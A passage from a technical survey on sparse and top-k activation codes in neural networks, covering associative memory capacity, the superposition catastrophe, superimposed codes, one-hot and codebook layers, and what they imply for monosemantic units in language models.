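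Tsodyks and Feigel'man showed in 1988 how large this gain is for units that are either on or off. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain*, extended the result to graded activities. Their units behave like ReLUs with a threshold, and general inhibition can raise or lower the input to all units together. They define sparseness as a = ⟨η⟩²/⟨η²⟩, where the brackets denote averages. If units are either on or off, a is the fraction that are active, k/n.

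As activity becomes sparser (smaller a), the maximum number of patterns per synapse on each unit grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)), so reducing a from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number of patterns about fivefold. The information per synapse changes only weakly, because each sparse pattern contains less information. The exact distribution of activities and the learning rule made little difference to the number of patterns. But when activities were graded and only strong activity could modify a synapse, recall distorted the patterns and the network retrieved much less information.

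For k near ln n, the formula of Treves and Rolls gives on the order of n²/(ln n)² patterns, the same as in the Willshaw model. Graded weights matter more at larger k, where the information stored in binary Willshaw synapses falls sharply but that in covariance synapses does not. This matters for top-k language models. Those of Takahashi and colleagues, for example, use a k of 64, about six times log₂ n, but this does not rule out heavy sharing because their weights are not binary.

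Better learning could increase capacity further. Elizabeth Gardner, whose work Dubreuil and colleagues summarise, calculated the maximum number of patterns that any choice of weights could store, and found that it grows with sparsity in a similar way. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) finds that Hebbian rules approach this maximum extremely slowly as patterns become sparser, so at realistic sparsity the Hebbian figures probably underestimate how many patterns a network with optimised weights could hold.

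In *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities*, Löwe and Vermet (2026) instead increase the number of connections by attaching weights to groups of r units. Setting r = 2 gives the ordinary pairwise memory. With about ln n units active, the network can store on the order of (n/ln n)ʳ patterns. If r also grows in proportion to ln n, the logarithm of the number of stored patterns becomes a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the number of possible active sets. This gets much closer to the binomial count, but even r = 3 requires a weight for every group of three units. Löwe and Vermet prove that any one chosen pattern is almost certainly stable. They do not claim that all patterns are stable at once or that the network can repair damaged ones. An ordinary neural network layer computes weighted sums of single units, so the relevant result is the one for r = 2.

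### From associative memory to trained layers

These calculations show that the top-k rule allows patterns to share units, despite its hard cap on how many are active. Two layers with the dimensions of the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues (n = 8,192 and k = 8), connected by binary synapses, could store about 410,000 random patterns with one wrong unit per recall. The average unit would belong to about 400 of them.

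The patterns that share a unit in these calculations are unrelated only because they are drawn at random. In a trained layer, the 400 patterns that share a unit might have as much in common as the red objects in the compositional code.

The advantage of sharing also depends on which resource is scarce. We could store the 6,900 patterns of the first example by adding a middle layer with one unit per pattern and k = 1. Each middle unit would need ten synapses from its cue and ten to its output pattern, for a total of about 139,000 active synapses, compared with 500,000 in the Willshaw memory. With exact cues, this network would also make no errors, whereas the Willshaw memory makes about one per recall. But the middle layer would require 6,900 extra units and nearly 14 million possible synapses.

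A layer trained by gradient descent will not necessarily use a large capacity. In the Willshaw memory, the experimenter chooses the patterns and a fixed rule sets the weights, whereas in a hidden layer training has to find both, and the loss may not reward storing thousands of arbitrary patterns. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* comes closer to a trained layer by learning the sparse patterns through competition instead of assuming them.

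Real features are also not random, and they often occur together, whereas the memory recalls one pattern at a time. Suppose the cues for chimpanzees and gorillas share five of their ten units. When the chimpanzee cue is active, each output unit in the gorilla pattern receives five signals from the shared units. In a half-full memory, the chance that it also receives the other five is 1 in 32, compared with a 1 in 1,024 chance that an unrelated unit receives all ten. Activating a gorilla unit this way is an error in the theory, although such overlap also helps a trained network to generalise from one ape to another. A layer that generalises well may therefore store fewer separate patterns than the formulas for random patterns predict.

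## Reading out several features that are active at once

Unlike a Willshaw memory, a hidden layer usually has to separate several features that are active together. Codes that are easy to identify one at a time can become ambiguous when combined. How often this happens depends on how much the codes overlap and how many units the top-k rule allows to be active.

### The superposition catastrophe

Suppose four on-or-off units encode four items as pairs: A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4}, C = {1, 3} and D = {2, 4}. Every pair is different, so the next layer can identify any item that is present alone. But A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so which two items are present cannot be determined from the activity. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) credits Christoph von der Malsburg with describing this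 problem, the *superposition catastrophe*, in 1986. "Superposition" here means laying one activity pattern over another. It does not require more features than units, and the example has four of each.

Graded activations remove most of the ambiguity. If A is present with strength a and B with strength b, the four units have the activations (a, a, b, b). If C and D are present with strengths c and d, the activations are (c, d, c, d). The two patterns are the same only if all four strengths are equal, though noise also makes them hard to tell apart when the strengths are nearly equal. The ambiguity returns if a third item can be present. The activations (2, 2, 1, 1) could come from A with strength 2 and B with strength 1, or from A, C and D with strength 1 each.

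Even when the activations determine which features are active, the next layer may need a nonlinear step to use them. Here, as in the pair code for coloured shapes, A + B = C + D, so no single set of weights can measure A while ignoring B, C and D.

Using one unit per item removes the catastrophe but can leave a related problem, the *binding problem*. In the compositional code for coloured shapes, a red square and a blue circle together activate the units for red, blue, square and circle, and so do a red circle and a blue square. Every unit is monosemantic and the next layer can read out all four features correctly, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Differences in strength can help here too, for example if a large red square activates its two units more strongly than a small blue circle does. Otherwise the layer needs one unit for each combination of colour and shape, which takes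 36 units instead of 12.

Identifying which features are active is easily confused with binding, which is working out which features belong to the same object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) proposes that polysemantic neurons damage binding in vision-language models, which process both images and text. It argues that if one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model may confuse a red circle with a green square. That would be a failure to identify features, and binding can fail even when every feature is clear. The study's score for shared neurons is also hard to interpret. For each neuron, it adds the shares of the response that belong to the two features, so a neuron that responds only to red scores as highly as one that responds equally to red and square.

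### Codes that stay readable in combination

William Kautz and Richard Singleton analysed codes for this situation in 1964, for use in document retrieval, and called them *superimposed codes*. Each keyword has a set of positions, a document's code is the union of its keywords' sets, and a search has to recover the keywords from the union. The key condition, later called *s-disjunct*, is that the sets of any s features never cover the set of another feature. When up to s features are active, a feature is then present exactly when all its units are active. The pairs in the example fail this condition for s = 2, because A and B together cover C.

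Codes built from straight lines can overlap and still satisfy the condition. In one example, 44 units are divided into four blocks of 11, and the units in each block are numbered from 0 to 10. Each feature has its own line y = a + bx, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and uses unit y in block x, for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If y exceeds 10, it is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. There are 121 such lines, and any two share at most one unit, so three other features can supply at most three of a feature's four units.

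This layer represents 121 features with 44 units and can show any three features at once, although each unit helps to encode 11 features. To detect a feature, a unit in the next layer needs a weight of 1 from each of the feature's four units and a threshold of 3.5. This works even if activations add up where codes overlap, because three other features contribute at most 3 to the sum. The drawback is that more units must be active, up to 12 for three features.

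Random codes show how the required width grows. Suppose each of N features uses each unit with probability 1/(s + 1). The chance that a given unit belongs to one feature and to none of s others is then about 1/(e × s), where e ≈ 2.72. Every feature needs at least one such unit for every choice of s others, and there are roughly Nˢ⁺¹ such combinations, so the number of units has to grow roughly as s² log N. For a million features with any ten present, about 4,000 units are enough. However, each feature then uses about 360 units, and ten features together activate about 60% of the layer, which is too dense for a top-k layer with a small k.

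The requirement becomes much weaker if the decoder may use more computation. In *compressed sensing*, a field of signal processing, an optimisation procedure can recover any s features and their strengths from about s log(N/s) measurements. A single network layer generally cannot carry out such a procedure. Shi and colleagues point out that a comparison with superposition has to specify the permitted readout as well as the statistics of the features.

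*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a readout that one layer can perform. The code is the sum of the directions of the features present. The decoder compares this sum with every feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if the result is positive for exactly the features that are present. With random directions, it can decode every set of up to about √(n/log N) features, so n again grows as s² log N. If features are present at random and their directions are well spread, it succeeds with high probability for up to about n/log N features.

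The gap comes from how interference accumulates. Two well-spread directions in a layer of n units overlap by about 1/√n. In the worst case, the overlaps of s features all have the same sign and add up to s/√n. If their signs vary at random, they partly cancel, and the total grows only as √(s/n). For n = 8,192 and N = 100,000, ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 27 features in the worst case and about 700 in the random case. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues do not restrict how many units are active, and a direction chosen at random generally involves every unit in the layer.

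### How k limits the codes

The limits that follow are deductions from the top-k rule, not published results. They start from the relation given earlier for codes that overlap little:

s × w ≤ k.

With k = 8, the layer can represent eight features at once if each uses one unit, four if each uses two, or one if it uses all eight. Features that share units need fewer units in total but are harder to separate. For any fixed set of winning units, the output depends on only k numbers, so even with sharing it cannot convey the strengths of more than k features that vary independently.

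When k is close to s, the number of features present, each feature can have only about one active unit. If eight features are present and k = 8, a feature that uses two units leaves too few for the others. The natural solution is then to give each feature its own unit, if the layer is wide enough. If the layer has 8,192 units but the data contain 100,000 features, and each feature activates only one unit, then about 12 features share each unit on average, and no other unit helps tell them apart.

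When k is larger than s, features can be encoded in combinations of units, but how much larger k has to be depends on the guarantee required. Suppose the next layer must identify every possible set of s features by checking whether all of a feature's units are active. Once N greatly exceeds n, most features share each of their w units with some other feature, so w other features are enough to activate all of a feature's units even when that feature is absent. To prevent s features from doing this, w has to be at least s + 1.

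The same reasoning gives the minimum number of active units. Start with one feature, which uses at least s + 1 units. A second feature must add at least s new ones, because otherwise the first feature and one other feature for each new unit could cover it. The next must add at least s − 1, and so on down to 2. The total is

(s + 1) + s + … + 2 = s(s + 3)/2.

This is 9 for s = 3, which the straight-line code reaches when all three lines cross each other in different blocks. A layer with k = 8, such as those in the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, could guarantee a correct readout for at most two such features. With k = 64, which Takahashi and colleagues use, the limit is nine. The guarantee requires k to grow roughly as s²/2.

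Random combinations of features are much easier. If each absent feature has a random code of w units, the layer signals it wrongly only when all w happen to be among the k winners. The expected number of wrong features per input is about

N × [number of sets of w among k units] / [number of sets of w among n units].

The following table applies this formula to N = 100,000 features and on-or-off units in layers with the dimensions of the two language models.

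| Units (n) | k | Features present (s) | Units per feature (w) | Features per unit | Wrong features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 0.08 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 49 | 0.00000004 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 32 | 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 195 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 391 | 0.00000006 |

In the wider layer, two units per feature give a usable code, even though each unit belongs to 24 features. The narrower layer needs about four, because its winners are a much larger fraction of the units. With only two, it would produce three times as many wrong features as correct ones. So combinations can work with k only two to four times s. These averages are optimistic if related features have overlapping codes, because real features often occur together in groups.

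The table also assumes that the features present have similar strengths. Uneven strengths favour dedicated units. Suppose a strong feature and a weak one each use four units and k = 6. All four of the strong feature's units win, but only two of the weak one's do. Those two may belong to many other codes, so the next layer cannot reliably identify the weak feature from them. If the weak feature had its own unit, the next layer could identify it whenever that unit won.

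When k is less than s, the layer has to drop or compress some information. Suppose an input has 12 features and k = 8. With one unit per feature, the layer drops the four weakest, which does little harm if the loss hardly depends on them. Alternatively, one unit can represent several features that usually appear together, such as fins and gills, but the layer then misses the rare cases where they appear apart. If the 12 features are the colours and shapes of six objects, the layer can encode them with six active units, one for each coloured shape. This fits within k = 8 and also solves the binding problem, but it needs the wider layer of 36 units.

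Features that never occur together can share a unit, but this does not help when several features are active at once. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which can use the same dimensions because they almost never appear in the same input. Sharing reduces the total width the network needs, but not the number of units that have to be active for a given input.

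### Networks that had to remember several words

If shared codes become ambiguous when several are active at once, a network that has to hold several items at once might learn selective units without a top-k rule. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), an earlier paper by Bowers and the same three colleagues, reports this result in a recurrent network trained to hold several words. A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back into itself, so it can keep earlier inputs active as new ones arrive. The 2015 study examined when selective units appear and whether they help with new words.

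Bowers and colleagues built words from a consonant, a vowel and another consonant. Each position had ten options, which gave 30 letters (some vowels had two characters) and 1,000 possible words. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of one to nine words in order, using a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. They also trained networks on the same vocabularies with one word at a time, so that these networks did not need to hold several words at once.

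A unit's selectivity score for a letter is its weakest response to any word containing the letter minus its strongest response to any word without it. A score of 1 means that the unit is fully active for every word with the letter and silent for all others. Any positive score means that the unit responds more strongly to every word with the letter than to any word without it.

Only the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary developed selective units. In the main run, 33 units scored at least 0.1 in absolute value, and together they covered 23 of the 30 letters. Fourteen scored above 0.5, each for a different letter. In five other runs, an average of 12.4 units scored above 0.5. These units formed a compositional code, because a unit for *k* was active for every word containing *k*, including words absent from training.

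The network trained on lists from the large vocabulary recalled lists of new words almost as well as lists of familiar ones, while the one trained on lists from the small vocabulary failed almost completely. The small vocabulary does not fully explain this failure, since a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right after a million trials. Bowers and colleagues attribute the failure to a learned bias toward familiar words. When a blend of patterns is ambiguous, choosing the most likely familiar words often gives the right answer, but it makes new words almost impossible to recall. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit each blend for this strategy to work.

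They also tested whether difficulty alone could produce high-scoring units. Training on single words became slower as they reduced the hidden layer from 200 units to 100, 50, 25 and 10, but no unit scored above 0.5. They also retrained two earlier networks that could recall new syllables, and these had 18 and 12 units above 0.5. A network that could not recall new letters had none.

When the researchers removed selective units one at a time, the network failed on about 25% of the words containing the unit's letter and on almost none of the others. But the score was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Removing one unit for *i* with a score of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with that letter. Removing another with a score of 0.99 had no effect, perhaps because the first unit could compensate for its loss.

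This is evidence that having several features active at once can favour dedicated units, but it does not test a top-k layer, because nothing limited how many units could be active. About 28 of the 200 units had activations above 0.5 for a single three-letter word. Most units were not selective, so the network seems to have combined dedicated and distributed codes. It had enough units to give each of the 30 letters its own, although it also had to represent each letter's place in the list. The results do not show what would happen with far more features than units.

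They may not generalise to other networks either. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, Martin (2021) varied the pressure to avoid the superposition catastrophe and found that more pressure did not produce more highly selective units. Martin also found that the class a unit was most selective for was rarely the one it was most important for. Bowers and colleagues allow that a network might hold several new items with distributed codes.

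### Other ways to separate active features

One remedy is to activate the features at different times. Bowers and colleagues describe a network that could remember John and Paul by switching repeatedly between their two patterns, so the patterns never blend. In a top-k layer, each moment would have its own k winners, and s would count only the features active at that moment. Transformer language models already separate features similarly, because each token has its own activations. The limits on s and w therefore apply to each token separately.

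Dmitri Rachkovskij and Ernst Kussul proposed *context-dependent thinning* in 2001 to reduce the number of active units when the codes of several features are combined. The method keeps only some of the units from each code, and which ones it keeps depends on the other features present. Four codes of 16 units can activate 64 units, and thinning could reduce these to 16, with about four from each code. Four units may still identify a feature if codes rarely overlap. Red would keep different units in a red square than in a red circle, so the thinned code also preserves some information about which features belong together. A top-k layer also keeps only some of the units, but it selects the strongest ones, so it isn't guaranteed to keep a similar number from each feature.

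### Computing with overlapping codes

A hidden layer also has to compute new features from those it receives. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives N on-or-off features and computes "A and B" for every pair of them. If each pair has its own unit, that unit adds the two features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both are present. This takes N(N − 1)/2 units.

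Their alternative connects each unit to a random subset of the features. A unit becomes active if at least two features in its subset are present. The next layer detects whether A and B are both present by averaging all the units connected to both. Other pairs may also activate some of these units, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are present. The number of units required for N features grows only as a power of log N. Networks with many layers need more width. Hänni and colleagues show how to compute N sparse features per layer with about N^(2/3) units, ignoring logarithmic factors, if extra layers remove the accumulated errors.

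These savings apply only to very large N. Each pair uses about (log N)⁴ units, and the layer needs at least (log N)⁸. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, the layer would need more than one unit per pair until N reaches about 10,000.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) sets a limit on any such method. To compute M chosen pairs in a fixed order, a network's parameters have to specify which pairs it computes, which takes on the order of M log M bits. A layer of n units has about n² connections, so if each stores a constant number of bits, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n features. For n = 8,192, the limit is about five million, ignoring constant factors. The same kind of counting limits the number of links in an associative memory. Representing M features without computing them requires far fewer units, with n growing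 only as log M if few are present at once.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to this limit, using about √M × log M units when at most two input features are present. In its simplest version, each output feature has its own random set of units, and both of its inputs send a signal of 1 to every unit in the set. Each unit subtracts 1 from its total, so the set is active only if both inputs are present. They report that later work found this mechanism in small networks trained by gradient descent. Allowing more simultaneous features requires many more units, with the number growing by a factor of about v × 2ᵛ × log N for v active inputs. A small network for the all-pairs problem in *Compressed Computation* (2025) does not approach the theoretical limits. It restricts the number of neurons but has plenty of parameters.

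Both constructions use ReLUs with thresholds, so the number of active units varies with the input, but few units need to be active. In the code of Adler and Shavit, each feature uses about log N units, so two features activate about 2 log N. In the random-subset construction of Hänni and colleagues, the number of active units is roughly the number of pairs present times (log N)⁴, which has the same form as s × w. A top-k rule with a large enough k might therefore leave these codes intact and even remove some weak interference, but neither paper proves this. The lower bound of Adler and Shavit does apply to top-k layers, because it does not depend on how the network computes.

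The random networks that make every pair readable without training have no bias, and their weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half the units are active on each input. The proof by Hänni and colleagues therefore does not extend to a top-k layer in which only a small fraction of the units can be active.

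## One winner per input: loss functions and codebooks

With k = 1, no two units are ever active together, so a layer cannot encode a feature in a combination of units. If the winner always outputs 1, the next layer receives only the winner's identity. In that case, a layer of n units sorts its inputs into at most n groups and discards every difference within a group. This makes superposition impossible, but a unit is monosemantic only if all the inputs in its group share one feature; otherwise, it is a merged unit.

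### Anthropic's one-hot models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues suggested that encouraging activation sparsity might produce models without superposition. Researchers at Anthropic later tried this, even training models with *one-hot* activations, where one neuron is active and all the others are zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that superposition disappeared, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They had initially thought that monosemantic models might be possible with a much higher loss, but concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

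The paper describes the experiment in a few sentences and gives no layer widths, losses or example neurons for these models, and no count of how many neurons were polysemantic. Its author contributions statement credits Brian Chen with the experiments and says that neurons in his models "typically activated in isolation". That is a weaker condition than k = 1, because combinations remain possible whenever two neurons are active. The missing widths matter because a one-hot layer with fewer neurons than features has to merge some features under any loss function. The paper gives a small worked example of why merging can reduce the loss.

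### How cross-entropy can favour merged units

Language models are trained to minimize *cross-entropy*, which is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over the data. The example has four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each determine a different next token. The layer has a single neuron that is on or off, so it divides the inputs into two groups. Within a group, the best prediction gives equal probability to each possible token.

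If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and zero loss. For each of the other three features, it assigns probability 1/3 to each of their tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens on every input, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Gradient descent therefore favors a polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

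Bricken and colleagues expect this to hold for highly sparse networks in general, except under squared error. There, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may have equal loss, or the monosemantic one may have lower loss if some features matter more than others. This exception is relevant to sparse autoencoders, which usually train on squared error.

A slightly larger case shows the difference between the two losses. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend the published example and do not come from the paper. Suppose six equally common features have to share three units, one of which is always active. The target is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other five. In a group of m features, the best output is 1/m for each of the m tokens. The squared error is then

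(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1)/m² = 1 − 1/m.

A group of m features accounts for m/6 of the inputs, so it adds (m − 1)/6 to the average loss. With three groups, the total is always (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, however the features are distributed among them. Cross-entropy adds (m/6) ln m for each group, which grows faster than m, so it penalises large groups.

| Features per unit | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
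| 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| One unit for each of the six features | 0 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy, the best use of three units leaves none of them monosemantic. Two of them could each represent a single feature, but only if the third represented four. Bricken and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in models with SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU may have done so for some neurons while making others even harder to interpret.

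How often each feature occurs can change which grouping gives the lowest loss. Suppose features A to D occur in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of inputs and the layer can form two groups. Cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.587, when A shares a group with D and B with C, because the two groups are then equally common. Giving A its own group raises it to 0.607. Squared error, however, is lower when A is alone (0.37) than when the features are paired this way (0.40). Cross-entropy can also be lowest with A in its own group, for example if A occurs in half of all inputs and the other three features are equally common. We might therefore expect common features to have dedicated units and rare ones to share.

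The features in these examples predict completely different tokens, which makes merging as costly as possible. In general, merging two features that have frequencies pᵢ and pⱼ and separate units raises the lowest achievable cross-entropy by

(pᵢ + pⱼ) × D,

where D is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their next-token distributions, weighted by how common each feature is. This is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the distributions are identical, so features that lead to the same predictions can share a unit at no cost, even if they have nothing else in common.

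### When one-hot units are scarce

The last row of the table shows that the argument depends on a shortage of units. With at least as many units as features, both losses can reach zero with one feature per unit, and merging features that require different outputs increases either loss. Training may still not find the separated solution, since the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte describes can occur without a shortage.

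With k = 1, however, a shortage of units is hard to avoid if features occur together. The examples assume that only one feature is present at a time. If several are present, the single winner has to represent the whole combination. If the next layer needs both colour and shape, the coloured shapes from earlier take 12 units with k = 2 but 36 with k = 1. Twenty features that can each be present or absent independently form about a million combinations. A layer with k = 1 may therefore run short of units when a layer of the same width with k = 8 does not.

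That could help explain why Korznikov and colleagues found apparently monosemantic units in wide top-k language models trained on cross-entropy. Their result, which a later section examines, seems to contradict Anthropic's.

Having a single winner can also be useful. Bricken and colleagues give the example of the word "the" in physics texts. If separate features represent "the" and physics, their effects on the next-token scores add up. A single feature for "the" in physics can make a sharper prediction, favouring physics nouns without favouring every word common in the subject. But a layer with k = 1 has to use such specific units for any distinction it represents, so it loses the generalisation that separate units would provide.

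The example also assumes that the neuron is either on or off. In an ordinary top-k layer, the next layer can use the size of the winner's activation. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives an example in which a single activation x produces scores of x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 for three outputs. The first score is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2.

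By the same method, a single neuron with activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for features A to D could let the next layer predict all four tokens almost perfectly. The neuron would be entirely polysemantic, and k = 1 would not prevent this. But the code would be sensitive to noise and would fail if two features occurred together.

### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation, a technique for compressing data, is also a k = 1 layer with on-or-off units. It replaces a vector z with the nearest of a codebook's entries, e₁, e₂ and so on. *Gaussian Mixture Vector Quantization with Aggregated Categorical Posterior* (2024) expresses the output as a one-hot vector multiplied by the matrix of codebook entries, which is the same calculation as a layer with one winner followed by its outgoing weights. The competition is equivalent too. The squared distance from z to eᵢ is

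|z|² − 2z·eᵢ + |eᵢ|²,

and |z|² is the same for every entry, so the nearest entry is the one with the largest value of z·eᵢ − |eᵢ|²/2. This is an ordinary unit's activation with weights eᵢ and a bias of −|eᵢ|²/2.

*A Theoretically-Grounded Codebook for Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) explains that this rule divides the vector space into *Voronoi regions*. Each region contains the points closer to one entry than to any other, so two inputs in the same region produce the same output.

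The best-known network of this type is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An encoder computes z from an image or a sound, the codebook replaces z with its nearest entry, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that entry. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, because a small change in z usually leaves the choice unchanged. The VQ-VAE therefore copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output, which is called a *straight-through* gradient.

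Suppose the codebook contains e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (4, 0) and e₃ = (0, 4), and the encoder outputs z = (3, 1). The nearest entry is e₂. If the gradient at the decoder's input is (1, −2), decreasing the first number and increasing the second would lower the loss. Copying this gradient to z and taking a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves z to (2, 3), whose nearest entry is e₃. According to *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021), the copied gradient is biased but works well in practice.

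Since the gradient bypasses the codebook, the reconstruction loss does not train the entries. The VQ-VAE adds one loss term that moves each chosen entry toward the encoder outputs assigned to it, and another that keeps encoder outputs close to their entries. For a fixed assignment, the best position for an entry is the average of its encoder outputs, as in k-means. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the goal as having each entry summarise a cluster of encoder outputs.

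This makes the position of a cluster important. In the one-hot targets used above, every feature was equally far from every other, so squared error had no preference about which ones to merge. In a codebook, merging two tight clusters with frequencies pᵢ and pⱼ, whose centres are a distance d apart, increases the mean squared error by

pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) × d².

If the codebook has too few entries, merging clusters therefore adds the least error when they are close together or rare. A merged entry may still represent something coherent, such as several similar sounds. But the encoder also learns, and the quantisation rule doesn't prevent it from placing unrelated inputs close together.

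Codebooks can have dead entries, just as other top-k layers have dead units. In one model that Tamkin and colleagues trained, each codebook had 10,000 entries, but only between 11 and 3,071 were active after training. Starting with fewer entries still made accuracy worse.

Van den Oord and colleagues compared the entries of a codebook with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Their network chose one of 128 entries 25 times per second and received no information about phonemes. Afterwards, the researchers assigned each entry to the phoneme that most often accompanied it. This assignment predicted the correct phoneme in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a random code. With 128 entries for 41 phonemes, a shortage of entries does not by itself explain the errors. The speaker's identity was also an unlikely cause, because the decoder received it separately. When the researchers changed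 the identity given to the decoder, the voice changed but the content of the speech did not.

They point out that an entry's meaning may depend on the entries before it, so a mapping that used those entries would be more accurate. The decoder receives a sequence of winners, one for each moment. Similarly, their ImageNet model represented each image with 1,024 winners, one of 512 entries at each position in a 32 × 32 grid. A unit that seems ambiguous at one position may have a definite meaning together with its neighbours, so k = 1 excludes combinations only if the rest of the network receives one position at a time.

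### Product and residual quantisation

*Product quantisation* divides a vector into parts and uses a separate codebook for each part. With g codebooks of m entries each, it stores gm entries but can produce mᵍ different outputs. Van den Oord and colleagues similarly represented an entire frame from a 3D game environment with three codes, each from its own codebook of 512 entries. These 1,536 entries can form about 134 million combinations. The reconstructed frames kept much of the scene, including the room layout and nearby walls, but not the exact pixel values.

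In top-k terms, the layer has g blocks with one winner in each. Whether the code is compositional depends on how the division of the vector matches the features. If one part of the vector contains colour and the other shape, six entries in each codebook represent all 36 coloured shapes, and each entry always means the same thing.

Now suppose two properties, c and s, are each 0 or 1, and a vector has two parts, c + s and c − s. A 1 in the first part means that exactly one property is present, but not which one. The second part is 1 if only c is present and −1 if only s is, but it is 0 both when neither is present and when both are. The two winners together always identify the input, but two of the six entries are ambiguous on their own.

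*Residual quantisation* applies several codebooks one after another. The first replaces the vector with its nearest entry, the second represents the remaining error, and so on. The output is the sum of the chosen entries. For example, a first codebook containing 15 and 25 and a second containing −2 and +2 can represent 13, 17, 23 and 27.

The entry +2 always adds the same number, but it may not always represent the same feature. If 13 and 17 stand for singular and plural nouns, and 23 and 27 for present and past verbs, then +2 means "plural" after 15 and "past" after 25. If 23 and 27 were also singular and plural nouns, +2 could mean "plural" in both cases. Later codebooks therefore allow composition, where an entry keeps its meaning, as well as arbitrary sharing, where unrelated features use the same entry.

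*Predicting Video with VQVAE* (2021) uses a related method that arranges the codes for video frames in a two-layer hierarchy. The top layer retains most of the global information, and the bottom layer adds fine detail. The same detail code could be useful in many scenes, but its effect on the final image may depend on the global codes.

### Codebook Features

Tamkin and colleagues used codebooks to make the hidden layers of language models more interpretable. At each codebook, they compute the cosine similarity between the layer's activation vector and every entry, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. They then replace the vector with the sum of the k most similar entries, each with a weight of 1. The codebooks follow the attention heads, the MLP layers or both. (Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately.)

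Choosing entries from a codebook limits the information that a layer can pass on. With 10,000 entries, a single choice carries 14 bits, 8 choices carry 91 bits and 100 choices carry 804 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers with 4 bits each carries 4,096 bits. In these models, however, the codebook's output is added to a *residual stream*, a vector that carries information from earlier layers past the codebook, so the next layer does not depend on the chosen entries alone.

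The researchers continued training already trained models on next-token prediction, adding a reconstruction loss. The chosen codebook entries receive gradients from the main loss, unlike the entries of a VQ-VAE. These models are therefore a test of what happens when cross-entropy trains a layer with k = 1.

#### A task with known features

The test used a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state led to ten randomly chosen successors with equal probability. A four-layer transformer received sequences of these states one digit at a time and learned to predict the next digit. To predict well, it had to recognise the current state and, after seeing the first digit of the next state, combine that digit with the current state. There were 100 states and 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit that followed it, but each MLP layer had only 128 neurons.

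| Codebooks | k | Entries per codebook | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

One winner was enough for the attention heads, but adding MLP codebooks with k = 1 made over a third of the generated transitions invalid. Larger values of k recovered most of the lost performance, although the models also differ in codebook size.

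Tamkin and colleagues examined the model with k = 1 in both places. In its last three MLP layers, they found entries that were active on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in state 40. Other entries represented a state together with the digit after it. As classifiers of states, the state entries had an average precision of 97.1%, where precision is the share of an entry's activations in which its state was present. The best individual neurons, with thresholds that gave the same recall, reached 70.5%.

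These results show that a layer with one winner can learn mostly monosemantic units under cross-entropy. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the competition, because the codebook had 10,000 entries and the layer it was compared with had only 128 neurons. A layer with 10,000 neurons and no competition might also have had more precise units.

When the researchers replaced the active codebook entries in the MLP layers with those for another state, the model's next-digit distribution moved close to the distribution for that state. The effect was stronger for entries that combined a state with a digit. Replacing entries in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had much less effect, so the network seems to have stored the state across several MLP layers.

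#### Merging with unused entries

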